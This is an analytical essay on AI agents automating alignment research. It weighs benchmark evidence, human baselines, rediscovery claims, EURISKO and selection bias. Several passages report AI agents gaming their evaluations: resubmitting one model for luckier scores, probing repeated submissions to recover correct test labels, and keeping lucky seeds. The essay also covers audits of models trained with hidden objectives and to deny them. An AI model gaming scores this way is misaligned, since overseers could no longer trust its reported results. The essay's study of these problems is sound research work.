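A model can become safer by becoming less useful. For example, one that refuses every question would do well on a jailbreak benchmark. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that require following precise instructions. They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

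Samples of this size give wide intervals. The paper estimates that a method could lose up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points on the instruction test and still pass. All ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. The check "rules out a collapse", as the paper puts it, but does not show that capability is unchanged.

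Each of the ten drops in instruction-following could be chance on its own, but it is less likely that all ten are. If the training made no difference and a rise were as likely as a fall, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. This calculation is rough, because the ten tests used the same prompts and some used the same untrained model. Even so, the fixes most likely reduced instruction-following slightly. Anthropic overclaims in its summary when it states that they worked "without degrading capabilities". The phrase in the paper's abstract, "largely preserving", is more defensible.

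### Held-out benchmarks, audits and larger models

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten, but some of these tests were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark tested the model in a new setting, where it uses software tools. For power seeking, it consisted of new games from a benchmark on which the agents had already been trying to improve the score. For privacy, it was the part of a familiar benchmark that deals with European data-protection law.

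Each held-out benchmark also had to concern the same mechanism as the others, which for deception was lying under pressure. The paper notes that a model that lies because it was told to is showing a different mechanism, which a fix for lying under pressure might not affect. The results therefore support a claim about lying under pressure, but not about deception in general.

A harder test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested, trying to draw out bad behaviour. A judge then rates the worst moment of the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. Chen and colleagues treat Petri as the real test because they had used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation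 length.

The size of the improvement varied much more than the word "beat" suggests. The paper gives exact figures for two failures in three-turn conversations. On prompt injection the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, most of the way to the safest score. On deception it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the audit records the worst moment in a conversation and the benchmarks average over many answers. But an executive would be badly mistaken to read 82% as the share of the model's deception that had disappeared.

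The same audits cast doubt on whether methods at the top of a leaderboard make models safer than those in the middle. On deception, a mid-ranked method did as well as the winner, with a rating of 5.4 against 5.7 and overlapping margins of error. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method also achieved nearly all the improvement. A deception method near the bottom of the ranking, whose benchmark score was still slightly positive, left the model with a rating of 8.1, worse than without the training. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they leave open whether the benefits level off or grow too slowly for such a small sample to detect. Either way, a small positive score or a small lead over a rival method is poor evidence of a safer model.

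The methods also worked when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, and it covers all ten failures instead of a single idea. The larger models were still small, though, because the originals had at most seven billion parameters. An earlier project suggests that results can also differ between models of similar size. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that takes one example of bad behaviour, generates training data from it and tunes a model until the behaviour is rare. The agent reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's failure rate on an independent sycophancy benchmark from 68% to 42%. On the project's own tests, it reduced the failure rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, by little more than 2%. The Llama model lost its general abilities so easily that the agent had to spend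 85% of the training budget on preserving them.

Chen and colleagues also had agents work directly on two larger open models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. Twelve agents spent a week on each. This time the score came from Petri and covered ten kinds of unsafe behaviour together. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. The researchers rejected any version that had become measurably more reluctant to answer harmless requests. On a variant of the closed-gap score, the best version of the 32-billion model that passed this check reached about 22%, while a version that failed it reached 48%. Without the check, the agents' search would have ended with a model that scored about twice as high partly because it refused too much.

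### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The trial closest to the use developers have in mind involved one of Anthropic's own models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had some initial training but had missed most of the alignment training the released model received. Chen and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to repair it. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker on a general index of capability, with 156 points to 158. The agent could create training data but could not change the training method, and it had to address all ten failures at once without making any of them significantly worse.

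The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

This shows that a slightly weaker model can find data that greatly improves a much larger commercial model's performance in an audit, which the Sonnet 4 trial had failed to do. It is much weaker evidence that 2,400 examples can replace a company's alignment training. Petri was an independent test in the main experiment, but here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% may partly reflect a good fit to this particular audit. Anthropic's full training also has to address problems outside these ten. According to the paper, the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, and the improvements have not been tested under extensive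 reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of building a commercial model.

Anthropic's summary describes the solution as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure used about 36 million. But the two procedures didn't produce the same result, so comparing their effort alone doesn't measure efficiency. The paper makes a narrower comparison, noting that the solution used between a hundredth and a thousandth as much data as the alignment stages of two open models' published training procedures.

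### How fair the human baselines were

Both experiments report that agents outperformed people. In neither did the two sides work under the same conditions.

| Experiment | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Two authors, seven days, tuning four earlier methods | Nine agents, five days, 800 hours in total, free to devise methods |
| Ten alignment failures | 28 researchers, up to eight hours per idea, 30 written ideas for seven of the failures, no chance to revise | Five agents per failure, up to 48 hours, roughly 150 scored methods, a score after each attempt |

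In the first experiment, two people working eight-hour days for a week would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also had a narrower job, which was to tune four published methods carefully. Their score of 0.23 is a reasonable measure of how hard the problem was before the agents started, but not of what two researchers could invent in 800 hours. Still, the agents' lead was very large, and it did not depend entirely on the starting directions people had given them. According to Anthropic, a team of agents without those directions reached almost three times the human score.

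The 28 researchers in the second experiment averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted their ideas through a web form, and the experimenters implemented them. The researchers never learned how an idea had scored, so they could not correct poor settings or drop a harmful component. An agent whose first attempt did badly would have made another. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

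The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. If that is wall-clock time, five agents working in parallel did about 32 hours of work. The delay implies that their first proposals were usually no better than the best of the roughly four ideas people had submitted for each failure. The agents got ahead through many rounds of trying, measuring and revising, which is a valuable ability but a different one from having better ideas.

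The comparison on deception depends heavily on which figures are used. Anthropic's chart shows 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but the first number is the average of the agents' best methods over several runs, and the second is the average of all six human proposals. Anthropic writes in the text that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human one. Depending on whether that means 20% or 20 percentage points, the best human proposal closed between 60% and just over 70% of the gap, though it was written before its author had seen any results. This proposal and the agents' best method had the same central idea, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

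Chen and colleagues acknowledge the inequality and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They note that the agents' figure is higher because it is the best of many noisy scores, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the study's participants. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

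Chen and colleagues suggest that present agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. In a further experiment, they compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets performed about equally well. But the agents in both sets first read a survey of methods that people had already published, so the experiment compared two amounts of human guidance and did not test agents without any.

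## Rediscovery of answers already known

Because the agents began with a survey of published methods, some of their success may lie in finding known answers again. Researchers use the word "rediscovery" for two different events. One is a deliberate test, in which someone gives a program a problem with a known answer. This can show that the method is able to reach the answer from the material it received, and nobody claims that the answer is new. The other is a mistake, in which someone announces a known answer as new, usually because the earlier work was unpublished or hard to find. The result may still be true and useful, but it isn't novel. The machine's share of the work is also in doubt, because the program may have read the answer instead of working it out.

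### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, a 1970s program that searched tables of numbers for equations, is the classic deliberate test of rediscovery. Pat Langley wrote the first version at Carnegie Mellon and developed later ones with Herbert Simon and others. One of the laws it recovered was Kepler's third, from 1619, by which D³/P² has the same value for every planet, where D is the planet's distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to complete an orbit.

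BACON needed only three of its rules for this. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity has the same value in every row, it reports a law. The table applies these rules to modern figures, with D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
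| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is constant. Measured values are never exactly constant, so a person also has to tell the program how much deviation to ignore.

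*High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, 1992) criticises AI models that start from hand-coded representations, meaning descriptions that a person has already reduced to the relevant features. BACON is one of its leading examples. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of reading them, and he spent years on a scheme that fitted the five regular solids between the spheres of the planets. BACON received two columns of numbers, both of which belonged in the answer. Chalmers and colleagues argued that its makers had chosen those columns with hindsight, and that this choice solved much of the problem. They also rejected the defence that a separate module could supply the representation ready-made, because they thought that perceiving what matters in a situation is inseparable, even in principle, from the rest of a person's thinking.

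Langley, Simon and their co-authors had claimed less than this criticism suggests. Their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987) presented BACON as an account of how scientists find laws in data, and left other parts of science, such as framing the problem, to other explanations. Simon also had evidence that finding laws in data was not trivial. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), he and Yulin Qin gave 14 students the planetary data without saying what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using search methods similar to BACON's. The choice of variables was not purely hindsight either, because Kepler had been asking since his first book in 1596 how the planets' periods depended on their distances.

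The student experiment can support both sides. Most of the students failed, so the answer was not obvious from the table. But four students did in one sitting what took Kepler more than twenty years, which suggests that much of his difficulty lay in the steps Qin and Simon had already done for them. Langley later conceded much of this in *The computational support of scientific discovery* (2000), which describes how developers of successful discovery programs had formulated the problem, engineered the representation, prepared the data and interpreted the output. The researchers who chose the benchmarks for the alignment agents did similar work for them.

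### Solved problems that a website listed as open

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

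The proofs were sound, but people had written them, and the model had found them by searching the literature. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher involved in the work, defended this as valuable because such searches are hard. He had a point, since GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed. An accurate announcement would have described a very good search tool. The correction came quickly because Bloom knew exactly what his label meant and happened to see the post.

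The episode is a poor guide to what models can do in mathematics now. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If the report is right, the result is almost certainly new, because the problem is so famous that mathematicians would have known of an earlier proof. Earlier work on obscure problems is easier to miss. This applies both to minor Erdős problems and to training methods for reducing sycophancy in small models, since no one person knows everything that others have tried.

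### Whether Claude discovered an enzyme system

Unpublished work is even harder to check against. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists gave Claude agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to search public databases for interesting new ones. The search took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that the agents narrowed more than 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed that some large viruses that infect bacteria have a long row of repeated DNA sequences beside the reverse transcriptase gene.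 The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had not yet published its findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes with Claude. He doubts that the finding was new and suspects that his work may have guided Claude to it.

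The two sides disagree less about novelty than the headlines suggest. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier published work that describes the system. It acknowledges that the enzyme was already known from a virus genome published in 2021, and claims only the arrangement around it, made up of the repeats and a partner gene. Mestre says that his group identified that arrangement more than a year before the announcement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that "many of us know about these systems". It seems that specialists already knew of the arrangement but had not published it. Scientists usually give credit for publishing first, so Anthropic can fairly claim the first published description. But the word "discovered" suggests that nobody had seen the system before, and the evidence is against that.

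The finding's importance is also unsettled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he suspected it was a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, called the results interesting but preliminary and noted that they do not demonstrate gene editing. A later copy of Anthropic's announcement describes the system's function as still unknown.

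Mestre's suspicion that his work leaked into the model is harder to assess. He points to how quickly the agents located such rare systems, and to their use of data from the same 2022 experiment that his group had analysed. But he says he cannot be sure, and that "coincidences happen" in a field where everyone does similar things. Anthropic states that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used his work.

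Anthropic has some evidence that its agent was not recalling Mestre's manuscript. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes session transcripts in which the agent spotted the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The company also asked seven of its models to describe the system from the same sequences. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files, with analysis tools available, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in many of the attempts it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. A model that was recalling the manuscript should have depended less on how it received the DNA. Infobae reports that in the same week a team that included Stanford researchers described similar arrays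 beside a different family of enzymes, which it had found with a model trained only on DNA.

This makes an independent finding plausible without proving it. Models can evidently detect the repeats once they examine the right DNA, but that does not explain how the agents came to examine it. Anthropic ran the test itself, and its scientists did not publish the exact prompts they used. An outsider with access to the prompts and the training data could probably settle the question. Until someone does, Mestre's suspicion is reasonable but unsupported. Alignment researchers who draft their papers with a developer's model could end up in Mestre's position.

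### How closely the alignment agents followed published methods

Nobody has accused Chen and colleagues of presenting old methods as new. The agents had to include at least five references in each write-up, so they credit earlier work, though not always accurately. The write-up of the best deception method gives the wrong title and year for the paper it extends, which a human proposal in the same study cites correctly.

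The agents stayed close to the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. On jailbreaks, the agents combined extra safety training with a published way of editing the part of a model's internal activity that governs refusal. When they switched to preference optimisation on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty because it scored better, they were still moving from one published family of methods to another. When the researchers removed the literature survey in a sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so this is only a hint that the survey mattered.

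Human experts were no more original, at least by the study's measure. Three Claude models with web search rated the ideas from 1 to 100 on how much they differed from earlier work and, separately, on how surprising they were. A score between 21 and 40 means a close variant of a published method or an obvious combination of standard ones. The agents' winning method scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41. Because Claude was judging work done largely by Claude, the agents' small lead over people means little. The finding that both groups mostly recombined known parts is more believable.

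Chen and colleagues then reran the search on both failures with a new rule that allowed a method to go on to training only if a Claude judge rated its surprise above 60. The winning methods' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, partly because of the rule itself. On sycophancy, the novel method beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audit. On power seeking, the novel method only matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did much better in the audit. Two reruns are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support treating novelty as a sign of quality. They do suggest that the agents sometimes miss a better method because they tend to start from the dominant published one.

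For a company that wants a less sycophantic model, an old method that works is arguably better than a new one. Other researchers have already used it and found some of its faults, and a reviewer who knows it can quickly check a variant. Much useful engineering consists of applying known methods carefully, and agents that do this cheaply are worth having. If Weil had said in 2025 that GPT-5 could find forgotten proofs, OpenAI would have had little to apologise for.

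Lack of novelty is no objection to a fix that passes its tests, but it matters if the company concludes from ten well-studied failures that the agents could also fix one nobody has studied. If its next model developed a fault that no earlier model had, the agents would have no literature to survey, and their success at adapting published fixes would be weak evidence that they could invent one. Chen and colleagues list such unknown failures among the limits of their approach, because they would also lack benchmarks. Convergence on one method is a risk even for familiar faults, since a hundred variants can share its weakness. The best deception method trains the model to answer consistently with and without pressure, and the paper cites a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can reinforce misaligned tendencies a model already has.

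### Planted flaws and finished research

Alignment researchers can also use known answers deliberately, as Langley did with Kepler's law. Ordinary use of a model rarely supplies such answers, but researchers can build what they call a model organism, a model with a hidden flaw trained into it. They can then ask an auditor who has not been told about the flaw to find it, and mark the answer right or wrong.

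In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to secretly pursue whatever it predicted its scoring systems would reward, even where those systems were mistaken. Three of four human teams uncovered the objective, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Anthropic later tested AI agents on the same model in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent uncovered the objective in 13% of runs, and adding an agent that pooled the findings of many runs raised this to 42%.

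*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a broader test. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the model doesn't admit to when asked. An auditing agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, so a developer could not have chosen the right tools for it by testing each one separately. The agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, and extra training against confessing made models harder to audit.

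That variation supports the main objection to such tests, that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on one narrow subject changes its internal activity even on unrelated text. An agent that could see these changes identified the subject far better than one that could only question the model. A flaw that emerged gradually during a company's full training might leave no such trace. An auditor looking for a planted flaw also knows that it exists.

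Planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones because researchers often train the model to deny them, whereas a natural fault such as sycophancy may show up in ordinary conversation. Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakens the traces that Minder and colleagues found, so test makers can reduce the problem. Still, a failed audit is more informative than a successful one. An agent that misses flaws its testers know about is clearly unfit to certify a model, while one that finds them may have learned only to recognise how people plant them. Judging how much a model organism reveals about a real system is, according to Bowkis and colleagues, among the hardest tasks to supervise.

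Testers can use published research as a source of known answers instead of planting their own. If a study came out after a model's training data ends, they can give the model the question and compare its answer with the published result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether a system could predict which of two research ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods, had performed better. The test used 1,585 pairs from papers published after the underlying model's cut-off date. The specially trained system was right 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the language-processing ideas that were also given to human experts, it scored 64.4% and the experts scored 48.9%. Ordinary leading models of the time did no better than chance.

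Such tests depend on the model not having seen the answer, and Mestre's complaint shows why a publication date may not guarantee that. Drafts can circulate for years before a paper appears, and an agent with web access can look up the result. Even when the model hasn't seen the answer, a published result gives testers less to check against than a planted flaw does. Testers can learn from a paper which of two jailbreak defences scored higher on a benchmark, but if the paper wrongly assumes that the benchmark measures safety, a model that predicts the result will get full marks even though the result doesn't show which defence is safer.

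## The attempts and human choices behind a reported result

A result can be true and new and still give a false impression of the system that produced it, because readers usually see the successes without the failed attempts. Selection occurs when people or the system choose which problems, runs and outputs to report. All research involves some selection, since researchers pick promising questions and drop ideas that don't work. It misleads readers when they don't know about it and assume a chosen case is typical.

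### Four kinds of selection

People first choose the problem. They can reasonably test a system where it is likely to do well, as long as they limit the conclusion to problems of that kind. For example, a win against the world chess champion is strong evidence of a program's skill at chess. A summary becomes misleading when it drops this limit and reports success on alignment problems that can be scored reliably as success at alignment research.

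People also choose the data a system receives and the terms in which it can express an answer. This is ordinary preparation if they use only what a researcher would know before finding the answer, but it is misleading if they use hindsight and then credit the program. Critics made this complaint about BACON, which was given two columns of numbers.

Researchers can choose which run to report because most modern systems behave a little differently each time. Training a model, for example, involves random numbers, and changing the seed that generates them produces a slightly different model. Whether it is fair to keep only the best run depends on how people check the outcome. If someone tries 10,000 combinations on a safe and one opens it, that combination is correct, and the failures affect only how much work it took. If 10,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about ten of them will get every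 toss right, but their record is no evidence that they can predict coin tosses. A mathematical proof is like the combination, while a benchmark score is more like the guesses because luck contributes to it.

Finally, someone selects the output to show. Lenat did this openly when he singled out about two dozen of AM's 200 or so new concepts as significant. A system's best work is fair evidence of what it can do at all, but a company can't learn from it how often the system does such work, or how long the staff would need to separate the good output from the bad.

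### EURISKO's fleets

EURISKO, Lenat's successor to AM, became famous for winning a war game called Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. EURISKO's fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, and a different EURISKO fleet won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

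Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains why the game suited the program. Fleet design decided most battles, so the program did not have to be good at tactics. There were far too many possible fleets to test systematically, and people had explored few of them. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, such as "Agility" and "MesonGun", and supplied a starting fleet that looked good. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

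Each morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleting rules he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. For this reason he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the value of most of them. He recognised the value of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted much of the program's time.

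Lenat was unusually frank, but his percentages are a judgement, not a measurement. He could have measured his share by running EURISKO for the same 1,300 hours without intervening and comparing the fleets. He also had an interest in giving the program a high figure. One of the cleverest tactics was a fighter that flew to the battle without a carrier and then dropped the extra equipment. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, writes that EURISKO found it "more or less accidentally" and did not properly appreciate its significance. The program's own records were also an unreliable guide to credit. Every concept had a slot for its creator's name. Johnson describes a rule that did nothing useful but whose rating kept rising because it found the most highly rated new concepts and entered itself as their creator.

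The tournaments are much better evidence that the fleets were good. Lenat could enter only one fleet a year, in a six-round knockout against people who were trying to beat it. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament. His nightly choices could have inflated scores in his own simulator, but not tournament results against strangers.

The wins are weaker evidence of insight into fleet design. Most opponents in 1981 brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun, while EURISKO had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat called such discoveries loopholes and doubted that much of what the program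 had found would apply to real ships. He also mentions that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so another contestant had probably reached much the same idea without EURISKO.

### Erdős problems with the failures counted

Lenat's readers cannot tell how many of EURISKO's ideas he threw away. Two recent studies of Erdős problems give a much fuller count of discarded answers. In the first, from early 2026, Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to look for answers to 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. An AI system screened the answers, and human experts evaluated those that remained. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports the outcome.

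| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Listed as open and tried | 700 |
| Addressed, after AI screening and expert review | 13 |
| Of these, already solved in earlier papers | 8 |
| Of these, seemingly new solutions by the AI alone | 5 |

A later survey, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), attributes the work to Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini, and counts four autonomous solutions instead of five. The two surveys may define "autonomous" differently, or someone may have found an earlier proof of the fifth.

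*From Solvers to Research* warns against dividing 13 by 700 and calling the result, just under 2%, the success rate, because the 13 include papers that the system found as well as problems that it solved, and "open" is only the website's label. Eight of the 13 turned out to have known solutions, so some of the other 687 may have them too. The share of new solutions is below 1% on either survey's count. The system may have produced more than were counted, because the AI screening may have discarded correct answers before an expert saw them.

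"AI solves five open problems" and "AI solves five of 700" could describe the same proofs. The number of problems attempted doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, but a mathematician deciding whether to use the system needs to know it.

The other study fixed the list of problems before the attempts began. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems that were open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, so experts don't need to judge the proofs. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom picked the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. In the official runs, each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the five systems Epoch tested, solved two of the problems (3%).

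That 3% partly reflects the limits on money and attempts. Epoch AI also lists every solution anyone finds, with or without AI. By late October, about two months after the announcement, the list covered 17 of the 68 problems, or a quarter. Epoch marks which solutions came from its official runs, so readers can separate the two counts.

Bloom's choice of problems made the test harder, whereas developers who choose their own examples usually have an incentive to make it easier. A month earlier, OpenAI had published results from Astra, which was not yet released, on ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that all ten came with Lean certificates. The certificates are excellent evidence for those results, but they do not show how many other problems Astra tried. Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 problems, probably fewer than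 someone who had seen only the ten earlier results would have expected.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Selection distorts the impression of how good a system is, and when the results are noisy scores rather than proofs, it also distorts the results themselves. Suppose that 150 training methods would each score 50 points on a perfect measurement, but real measurements have random errors with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the error) of 3 points.

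The chance that any one score is more than 2.6 standard deviations too high is about 0.0047. The chance that none of the 150 scores is that far off is 0.9953 to the power of 150, or about 0.49. The best score therefore has about a 50% chance of being at least 2.6 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points, too high. The top score on the leaderboard would be about 58, even though that method's true score is 50, like all the others.

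| Equally good methods tried | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | The same with 3 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5 points |
| 150 | 2.6 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10 points |

Three points is a realistic amount of noise. If a model gets three-quarters of the questions right on a 200-question benchmark, the sampling error of its score is about three points, and the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used averaged about 200 test examples.

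The assumption that all the methods are equally good is the worst case. If their true quality also varies, the best score belongs more often to a method that really is better. When both quality and noise follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is due to luck is

noise² / (noise² + spread²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the methods' true quality. With 3 points of noise and a spread of 10, the share is 9/109, or about 8%. The best of 150 methods would then lead the average by some 27 points, of which only about 2 would be luck. The bias is therefore most serious among close rivals, such as the top few methods on a leaderboard after many hours of small improvements.

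How to remove the effect of luck depends on its source. If a method did well because of a lucky seed, training the model again with a new seed will show this. If the method happened to suit the test questions, it will do well on every rerun, and only new questions will expose the luck.

### Lucky seeds and leaked answers

Because scoring was unlimited, some of the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment could search for scores that were high by chance. In the most extreme case that Wen and colleagues describe, an agent repeatedly trained models from many random seeds and used the best-scoring one to train the next generation, so the luck in each round could carry over to the next.

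Agents could also use the score to work out the correct labels. Each test item had only two possible labels, so an agent could change one prediction, resubmit the set and see whether the score rose. Agents estimated which five predictions were most uncertain and recovered the correct labels for them this way.

Limiting submissions stopped this behaviour only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and did the same things. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the task resistant to cheating, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

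Trying many seeds can be legitimate. One of the agents' best methods, which scored 0.93, trained 16 models from different seeds and averaged their predictions after trimming the extremes. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, while keeping only the best seed increases it.

The team's main check was to try two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and code. A lucky seed or a leaked label from the chat data would not help there, so the better method's success on mathematics is good evidence that it works. The check still involved selection, because the researchers chose which two ideas to move and could tune the settings for the new data. To measure how much of the 0.97 on chat was luck, the team would also have needed a second set of chat questions that no agent had ever received a score on.

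Wen and colleagues chose a problem that suited automation, and no test of the methods can correct for that choice. The details of the task suited automation too. They chose a pair of models with a substantial gap between them, both small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. These choices are sensible for a first experiment, but they mean that its success does not show how agents would do on alignment problems in general.

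### The best of roughly 150 methods

Chen and colleagues write that each of their headline scores is the best of roughly 150 and therefore biased upwards. If the noise were 3 points and the methods equally good, the excess would be about 8 points. That would be a small part of the 82% of the gap closed by the method for deception, but nearly a third of the 26% closed by the method for sycophancy. It would also bias the comparison with people, because the best human proposal for each failure was chosen from only about four and would have gained about 3 points from luck. The human gain might be smaller still, since the researchers trained a model from three seeds for every human idea.

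The choice of models has a smaller effect in the same direction. For each failure, the researchers picked the small model with the most room to improve. They reasonably wanted to imitate the task of fixing a fault that a model actually has. But a model can look worst partly because it was unlucky in its first test, and some of its later improvement is then a return to its usual level.

The team required each agent to write up its method before training and allowed no later changes, so no agent could invent a justification after seeing the score. Another AI model then read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that resubmitting was rational. It was right according to the table above, since ten submissions of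 one model would gain about 5 points if the noise were 3. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method that the paper reports.

The statistical problem remains even when cheating is caught. An agent that honestly tries 150 slightly different versions of a method gets about as much help from luck as one that submits the same version 150 times. The Petri audits address this problem because the researchers did not use them to select anything, so the improvement in those audits cannot come from picking the luckiest score. The researchers also trained larger models with the chosen methods, which was a further safeguard because a lucky seed would not carry over.

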